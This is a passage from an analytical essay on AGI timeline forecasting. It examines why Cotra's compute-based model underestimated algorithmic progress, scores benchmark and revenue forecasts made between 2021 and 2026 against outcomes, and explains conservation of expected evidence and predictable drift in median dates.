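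But Cotra's estimate looks too low anywhere in that range. At a rate of only two for algorithms, the simplified formula gives 2033.

| Growth in effective compute | Basis | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | Cotra's rates after 2025 | 29 years | 2049 |
| 3.6 times a year | Cotra and Davidson's growth, according to Alexander | 21 years | 2041 |
| 7.2 times a year | Measured growth in computation, algorithms at the low end of Epoch AI's range | 13 years | 2033 |
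| 10.7 times a year | Measured growth in both | 11 years | 2031 |

All these dates depend on the requirement of 3 × 10^34 operations, which nobody has tested. Alexander argues that the horizon estimates were also off, because seconds turned out to be too short and years are probably too long. Those errors roughly cancel, so the average is about the same. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough would reject the whole calculation. The LEAP experts' conditional median in 2026 was still 2050. So Cotra's date was too late by the standards of Cotra's own model, but that doesn't establish Alexander's broader view that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

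### Why the estimate for algorithms was so low

The simplest explanation is that Cotra had little data. The main source was a single study by two OpenAI researchers, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which had set a new standard in recognising photographs in 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, which means the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure such progress, a 2013 review by Katja Grace that mostly predated modern machine learning. Cotra admitted having done "very little research" on the trend and having spent less time on it than on any other main input.

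Better measurements came later. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that it fell sixfold every year. Alexander blames Cotra's error on the choice of an easy, old task where researchers had already made the obvious improvements. That may be part of the reason, but the 2022 estimate also came from image recognition, and its doubling time was still much shorter than 16 months.

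Thin data does not explain everything, because Cotra then lengthened the 16-month figure to between two and three years. Cotra argued that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like image recognition but not yet for a transformative model, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both arguments are sensible, but the adjustment moved the estimate further from the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about a third of the gap between the assumed and measured rates, and the slow rate in the source accounts for the rest. Without the adjustment, growth would have been about 4.7 times a year instead of 3.6, and the simplified date would have been 2037 instead of 2041.

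In the same study, Hernandez and Brown also found faster progress in machine translation, where the computation needed had fallen 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They thought their image-recognition figure probably underestimated progress at the frontier, partly because it left out the gains that first make a new ability possible. With the translation rate, the simplified formula gives 2031, the same year it gives with the data Epoch AI collected years later.

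Cotra can't fairly be faulted for not simply using that rate, because it covered three years that happened to include the invention of the transformer. Over 21 years, commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed only every 13 months, and the six fields in Grace's review had halving times of 13 to 36 months. A slow central estimate was reasonable on that record, but being so sure of it was less reasonable. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress as a fixed number when it should have been a range. A range wide enough to cover both image recognition and translation would have given early dates much more probability, even if the median had barely moved.

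### The wish to sound respectable

Some critics suspect that forecasters started with a distant date in mind and chose inputs that produced it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that calculations based on the brain couldn't settle the date. He cited a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, which matched Cotra's date of 2050. A model with this many adjustable inputs can produce almost any date, so its author can stop adjusting when the answer sounds sensible, without meaning to mislead.

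Direct evidence of such a preference comes from a reader of Cotra's report, Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had commissioned it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, which summarised the report for a general audience, Karnofsky thought it was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, and that its treatment of long tasks definitely erred on the cautious side. But Karnofsky also described "an intuitive preference" for erring in that direction, connected with the idea that extraordinary claims carry a burden of proof, and ended up with dates similar to Cotra's. Erring this way is a good policy for persuading sceptics, but it biases a forecast by moving the estimate away from what the forecaster thinks the arguments support.

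The evidence is weaker for Cotra. The input that proved wrong had the fewest sources to choose from, which left little room for a preference to affect it. Cotra had more freedom in weighting the anchors, and the 2022 revision showed that other reasonable choices led to an earlier date. But 2050 was about ten years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so someone trying to sound respectable in 2020 would probably not have chosen it. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share them widely. Thin data and an overly narrow range explain the error well enough, though a wish to sound respectable may have added a few years.

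### Did the AI winters lengthen forecasts?

If memories of the winters made forecasts longer, people who lived through them should give later dates than their younger colleagues. In 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled a group close to this, the hundred most-cited authors in AI, whom they describe as senior and older than the average academic. They also polled published researchers in the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050 in both groups. For a 90% chance, it was 2070 among the highly cited authors and 2093 among the Greek researchers, the opposite of what we would expect if memories of the winters made forecasts longer. But fewer than thirty people answered in each group, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask their ages.

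In the much larger 2016 researcher survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a respondent's HLMI date. But respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, and those with degrees from North America in about 74. The winters could have had a stronger effect on American research culture, which teachers then passed on to students who never experienced them. Many other differences between the regions could explain the gap, though, and a memory shared by everyone in a field would not show up in a comparison by seniority.

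Polls from before and after the winters support the explanation a little more. Müller and Bostrom reprint a 1972 poll, taken just before the first winter, in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to reach adult human intelligence. About 40% said "more than 50 years", the most common answer. Another poll was taken in 2006 at a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. The audience included all the surviving participants in the field's founding meeting. In that poll, 41% said that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen. Opinion apparently became more pessimistic over a period that included both winters, although the 2006 question asked about a more demanding goal.

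Not everyone was pessimistic, and a forecast seems to have depended at least as much on who was asked as on when. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who compared computers with the brain, projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive by about 2010. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the 2012–13 poll, people attending conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040, ten years earlier than the median for the highly cited authors.

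Some skeptics did cite AI's past failures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questions because they showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". But Dreyfus had published a book-length attack on the field in 1972, so the winters can only have confirmed a view he already held. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past forecasts for Open Philanthropy to decide whether earlier hype should change present-day estimates. He had the impression that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism. This is the best evidence that memories of the winters lengthened forecasts, but it is one reader's judgment of what experts wrote and said, and it concerns the decades before deep learning.

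None of these surveys or reviews isolates the effect of the winters. To do that, researchers would need to compare forecasters who were alike in training, field and date of forecast but differed in their experience of a winter.

If the AI winters did lengthen forecasts, that would have been a reasonable response. Decades of failed promises are evidence that AGI is hard, so a rational forecaster should have predicted a later date in 1990 than in 1970. The memory would become a bias only if people gave it the same weight after deep learning changed the field's methods in the 2010s, for example by dismissing GPT-3 because expert systems had disappointed investors in the 1980s. Cotra's 2020 report avoided this mistake. It started from the success of deep learning, and the figure that proved wrong came from measurements made between 2012 and 2019.

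## Did AI progress outrun what forecasters expected?

Cotra underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, but that was one input to one model. Between 2021 and 2026, hundreds of other people forecast specific AI results whose outcomes we now know, and most of them also expected slower progress than occurred. The size of the error depended a good deal on who was forecasting and how closely they followed the field.

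### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, describes a contest he commissioned in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prize money by making accurate predictions. The forecasters estimated the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested computer vision. The other two were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level.

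When the forecasts were made, the record on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges the forecasters were 90% sure of. The two vision scores were close to the forecasts, one about two points above and the other about four points below.

The MATH result came from one model, Minerva, which its developers announced on the last day that counted. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Because the outcome depended on one day, it is weak evidence that people underestimate AI in general, but the forecasters should still have given a jump of that size more than a tiny chance.

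The second year was a fairer test. In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was 69.6%, slightly lower than Steinhardt expected (41st percentile of the forecast), and the MMLU result was 86.4%, slightly higher (66th percentile). The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and again fell far short on MMLU. Their first miss was arguably bad luck, but this one was avoidable. Steinhardt had publicly called their median of 72.5% too low, because combining two already published methods should give 74.2%.

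Over the same months of 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on threats to humanity and on shorter-term questions about technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those 38 concerned AI performance, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students.

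| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster is surprised by fast progress about as often as by slow progress. Over many questions, the probabilities they gave to results at least as good as the actual ones should therefore average about 50%. The experts averaged 24.6%, a moderate miss that bad luck could explain, since there were only four questions. The superforecasters averaged 9.7%, which is much harder to explain by luck.

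Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give a combined ratio of about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the same language models produced most of the results, so the true ratio is far smaller.

General caution about new technology doesn't seem to explain the superforecasters' AI forecasts, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the total was 0.01 million. The domain experts were further off on both, at $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. Specialists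 in each field apparently expected more of their own technology than outsiders did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm as well as knowledge.

Some superforecasters had also missed the news. In the tournament's first stage, which centred on July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50% around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in the second stage, but Steinhardt thinks they probably still underpredicted progress.

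These early misses fit the updating hypothesis. People who underestimated progress in 2021 and 2022 had good reason to revise their forecasts. Forecasts on the harder Metaculus AGI question and in the researcher survey both moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023. The next question is whether they moved too far.

### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. If excitement was distorting anyone's forecasts, it should have distorted theirs. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

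| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

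On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting scores. Some forecasts were therefore less bold than they look when compared with those scores.

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, which is roughly what we would expect from people without a strong bias in either direction. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. Others hadn't extended the existing trend.

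The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point.

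But they overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the actual figure was 0.625%. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. So the group that hype should have influenced most overestimated public attention but underestimated sales and one serious danger.

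### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) predicted faster progress than almost any survey. In its detailed scenario, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project included many numbers so that it could check the scenario later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with actual progress on each measure, and finds that progress overall was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

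The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. The estimated speedup of software research from AI was also lower than in the scenario, mostly because the project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

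The overall grade depends on some choices about method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of all fifteen gives 0.75. The grade for the length of programming task that AI can complete is 0.66 against the graph the project originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 against a corrected version. The project reports both, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for what it told the public, because readers in 2025 saw the uncorrected graph.

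This is the best example, though a limited one, of a later forecast that overestimated the pace, as the hype hypothesis predicts. The scenario described the path its creators thought most likely, and their median dates were later. If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029, still far earlier than most experts expected. The scenario's creators put the jump about a year later than that, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

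The gap also narrowed in 2026. By October, progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In November, Mowshowitz judged that the doubled pace METR had found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

### Forecasts of time horizons

The time horizon became the most closely watched measure of AI progress after Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has each AI system attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time t:

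P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The exponent b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same formula gives 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, and AI systems usually finish much faster. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

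The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On most of METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

A reasonable forecast depended on which trend the forecaster extrapolated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the long-run trend gives about 9 hours by November 2026, and the recent trend gives about 25. The outcome was close to the faster trend. Forecasters in early 2025 could not have known which trend to use. Estimates from METR's earlier set of tasks put the recent doubling time at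 165.3 days, which gives only about 13 hours.

Some people had thought even faster progress was plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher who moved his AGI timeline later after GPT-5, had believed models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that.

By the spring of 2026, forecasters had more data to extrapolate, but many still predicted slower growth than the recent trend implied. In April and May, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that anyone would measure by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, while extending METR's trend since 2023 would have given nearly 6. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes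 for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people eight hours, and the median expert expected this by 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had expected much slower AI progress than specialists did, but here they expected slightly faster progress. This change is consistent with rational updating, since people whose earlier forecasts were most wrong should revise them most, but the two surveys did not question the same people.

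Cotra's 2026 forecasts show how a single measurement can mislead in the other direction. In January, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below 40. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

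METR's figure of 27 hours in November is much closer to the January forecast. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach only about 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra knew the February estimate was shaky, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also cited cases where AI agents had completed weeks of very precisely specified work, unlike METR's tasks. The comparison is inexact because METR changed its tasks and Cotra was guessing at a true ability that METR might not be able to measure. On the evidence so far, though, the revision made the forecast worse.

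The horizons are uncertain, especially the long ones. METR warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but plausible errors could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR's change of tasks in January had shifted the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any version of the reanalysis did.

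Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the earlier growth was easier than it looked, but this can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the longest time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

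### Mathematics

Forecasters missed by the widest margin in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. LEAP gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. AI solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

LEAP's forecast may still have been reasonable, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of an early solution. That averages 4% a year over fifteen years. People who expected AI to improve steadily would have put less than that on the first year or two, so the forecast implied that a solution in 2026 was very unlikely. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

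Todd attributes the error partly to FrontierMath scores rising much faster than expected, and partly to having assumed that AI would find it much harder to produce new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers. That assumption was common and sensible. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict what happened, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

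The accuracy of FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on who made them. After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The AI Digest respondents had already predicted, correctly, 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. The AI Digest group was younger and more excited about AI than the LEAP panel, which was chosen for its expertise, and its forecasts on this benchmark were far more accurate.

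### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the eighteen months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
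| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
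| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 (Todd) | on course in October |
| Effects on GDP and employment | none large by now (Todd and most forecasters) | none large |

Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible, since progress could have slowed. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Early gains tend to multiply, so a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% could later double from 10% to 20%, but Todd had in effect been expecting a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd corrected both problems at the end of 2025, and later forecasts improved.

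Todd's comparison is useful but informal. He chose the measures, and most of the groups appear on only some of them, so they weren't all scored on the same questions. The verdict on company leaders is especially generous. Todd found that events they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen, so an event can take three times as long as predicted and the forecast still counts as nearly right. By the same standard, a prediction of AGI in three years becomes three to nine years, which is a large difference to anyone making plans.

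Todd's ranking doesn't hold on every question. In LEAP's spring survey, superforecasters forecast slightly longer time horizons than experts did. Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

Still, the errors are fairly consistent in direction. If hype had caused the shortening after 2022, forecasts from 2025 and 2026 should mostly have been too high. But the AI Digest survey was about right on benchmarks, LEAP was too low, and the main overestimates came from *AI 2027* and company leaders, who were among the most optimistic forecasters. Experts as a whole were still catching up with the evidence.

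### Do accurate forecasters have shorter timelines?

The people who predicted recent progress best don't seem to agree about when AGI will arrive, so their accuracy doesn't tell us which timelines to give more weight. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

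Someone can expect AGI in 2060 because they think AI will improve slowly, or because they think it will improve quickly at tests that have little to do with AGI. Ege Erdil, whose timelines are long, disagrees with the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland largely for the second reason. High scores, even accurately predicted ones, therefore don't settle which of them is right.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk were also all close to zero, although only 38 questions had resolved, and few of those concerned AI. Its organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about human extinction to trust.

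Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to longer periods at all. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months and may be a bad one for the next few decades. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. It will take fifty years on average to happen, and until then a forecaster who says 0% every year will score better than one who says 2%. When it does happen, the forecaster who said 0% will be badly wrong.

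Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend, which suggests that such rules do well on ordinary questions. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. A superforecaster who built a strong record on questions like these could easily have learned to expect too little change in AI.

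### What the scored forecasts leave out

There are fewer independent tests here than questions. MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems are all mathematics, and advances in the same training methods raised most of the scores, so forecasters who underestimated progress on one were likely to underestimate it on the rest. It would be more accurate to count two or three big surprises, from language models in 2022 and from reinforcement learning on checkable problems from 2024, than dozens of separate failed forecasts.

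Scored forecasts also come mainly from the area where AI has improved most, because of how questions are chosen. Forecasting contests need results that everyone can agree on, so organisers look for tests with clear answers, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. The record is different in less tidy areas, where forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment, and the driverless-car predictions of the 2010s were mostly too optimistic.

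A high score can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and they suit someone new to a project. An experienced employee relies on years of background knowledge, deals with other people and often has to decide what success means. METR found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it works.

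In the comparison with data from inside AI companies, Naam estimated that the best models in September 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, and it was probably too high, since METR's direct measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success. But even the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured in May is about 15 times OpenAI's estimate.

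Revenue, however, grew faster than almost every group of forecasters predicted. Customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful, so this growth counts against the idea that AI has improved only at passing tests. But models that need supervision can still be worth a great deal of money, so fast revenue growth is compatible with models completing only short real-world tasks on their own.

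The most relevant evidence for a forecast of AGI would be how well AI does ordinary work, judged by employers' standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that scored highest on its index of benchmarks. There are few dated forecasts of such results. One comes from Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher who had earlier tried to hand over parts of the job to AI. Hong and colleagues report that AI failed every task, and that Ho expects this to change by the end of the decade.

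## Did AGI forecasts drift in a direction that could have been predicted?

Predictable drift in AGI forecasts is a mistake no matter when AGI arrives, so we can check for it without knowing the outcome. If someone in 2021 could have worked out how far their forecast would move on average by 2023, they should have moved it that far in 2021.

The rule behind this check is conservation of expected evidence: a rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. It follows from the law of total probability. For an event A and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

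P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)

A forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule will assign A a probability of P(A given E) after seeing E, and P(A given not E) otherwise. By the law of total probability, the forecaster's present probability for A equals the average of these two possible future probabilities, each weighted by its chance of occurring.

The same argument works for any number of possible findings and at every later date. That makes a rational series of probabilities a martingale, a series whose expected next value is its present value:

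E[p(t+1), given everything known at t] = p(t)

### Why a steady slide can be rational

A rational forecaster can know which way they will probably move next, though people often take the rule to mean they can't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, will almost certainly become more confident. They have a 99% chance of going up by one point and a 1% chance of going down by 99, so the expected change is zero.

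A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a statistical study of the site's forecasts, uses a die to show how a rational forecaster can lower a probability ten times in a row. Someone rolls a ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, once a day for ten days. The chance of rolling at least one 0 starts at 65%. If no 0 appears, it falls to 61% after the first roll, 41% after five, 10% after nine and zero after ten. Each fall offsets the 10% chance that the probability would have jumped to 100% that day. On the first day, the expected probability after the roll is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61%, or 65%, the same as before it. No 0 appears in about a third of such games.

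As in the die example, the probability that AGI arrives by 2030 should fall as the years pass, if forecasters learn nothing else. After 2020 it rose instead, so that example doesn't justify the shift. But a steady rise can be rational too. The blog post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes people whose probability rises gradually because the one event that would have sharply reduced it keeps not happening. A reader replied that most of their large revisions had been towards earlier AGI, and that their median had moved from about 2050 to the early 2030s. They had initially given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving as they grew.

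Suppose a forecaster with that 30% doubt gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance if the improvement continues and a 5% chance if it stops. The overall probability is 29.5%. It has a 70% chance of rising by 10.5 points and a 30% chance of falling by 24.5, so the average change is zero. The forecaster will still most likely raise the estimate, along with everyone else who is watching.

The rule does limit how likely a large rise should seem beforehand. Carlsmith points out that nobody should give more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. If Metaculus users in 2022 had given a 10% chance that the harder AGI question would resolve by October 2031, they should have given at most a 20% chance that they would ever raise this to 50%, because a higher chance would have pushed the average of their possible future forecasts above 10%. In 2023 they did reach 50% for that date. The 10%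 is invented but plausible, and it would make the jump unusual but not close to impossible. By the same rule, the chance of Irpan's rise from 10% to 25% was at most 40%, and the chance of Cotra's from 15% to 35% was at most 43%.

### Why median dates drift later

Most arguments about AGI timelines compare median dates, but a median date can drift predictably, so it is not a martingale. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 is certain that AGI has a 4.5% chance of arriving each year. The median is then 15 years away, in 2035. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2021, the chance is still 4.5% a year and the median is still 15 years away, so it is now 2036. The forecaster can predict from the start that the median will move one year later every year until AGI arrives.

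The chance of an early arrival only partly offsets this delay in the median. In the first year, there is a 95.5% chance that the median moves one year later and a 4.5% chance that AGI arrives and the date moves about 14 years earlier. On average, the median moves about four months later. The mean date, by contrast, is a martingale, so its expected change is zero. It starts about 22 years away, so an arrival in the first year would bring it forward by 21 years. At a 4.5% probability, that balances the likely one-year delay.

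How fast a median should drift depends on the forecast. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving this year and it doesn't, their new median is the date by which they previously gave it a 52.5% chance of arriving. If their forecast is concentrated in a few years, the median may move later by only months. If they are unsure whether existing methods are enough, it can move by more than a year, because each year without AGI is also evidence against the hypothesis that it is near. In the earlier worked example with scaling and breakthroughs, six years without AGI moved the median eight years later.

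Critics can mistake this drift for evasion. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post written for the effective altruism movement, cites Metaculus' move from 2030 to 2033 during 2025 as an example of "kicking the can down the road". Some of that delay was due to time passing without AGI arriving. But the harder question's median moved by more than three and a half years in eleven months, and the passage of time probably explains no more than about one of those years. Forecasters also had a reason to expect AGI later, because reasoning models' gains had spread less than hoped to other kinds of work, though this may or may not have justified a change of that size.

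Because of this drift, even an unchanged forecast date implies some evidence of faster progress than expected. The researchers' HLMI date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, but six years without HLMI should by themselves have moved it somewhat later.

### Three tests for predictable revisions

Economists have tested forecasts of inflation, growth and oil prices for predictable revisions since at least the 1980s. The simplest test checks whether one revision predicts the next. If forecasters use everything they know, including their own past forecasts, successive revisions should be uncorrelated. A positive correlation means that they adjust too gradually, and a negative one means that they overshoot and then reverse. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) applied this idea to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation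 in 50 of the 51 tests.

The second test compares revisions with the errors that remain after them. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, which a journal published in 2015, start from a group of forecasters who are rational but don't all look at the news. In each period a share λ of them keep their old forecast, and the rest adopt the best forecast available. It follows that:

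outcome − average forecast = [λ / (1 − λ)] × latest revision of the average + an unpredictable error

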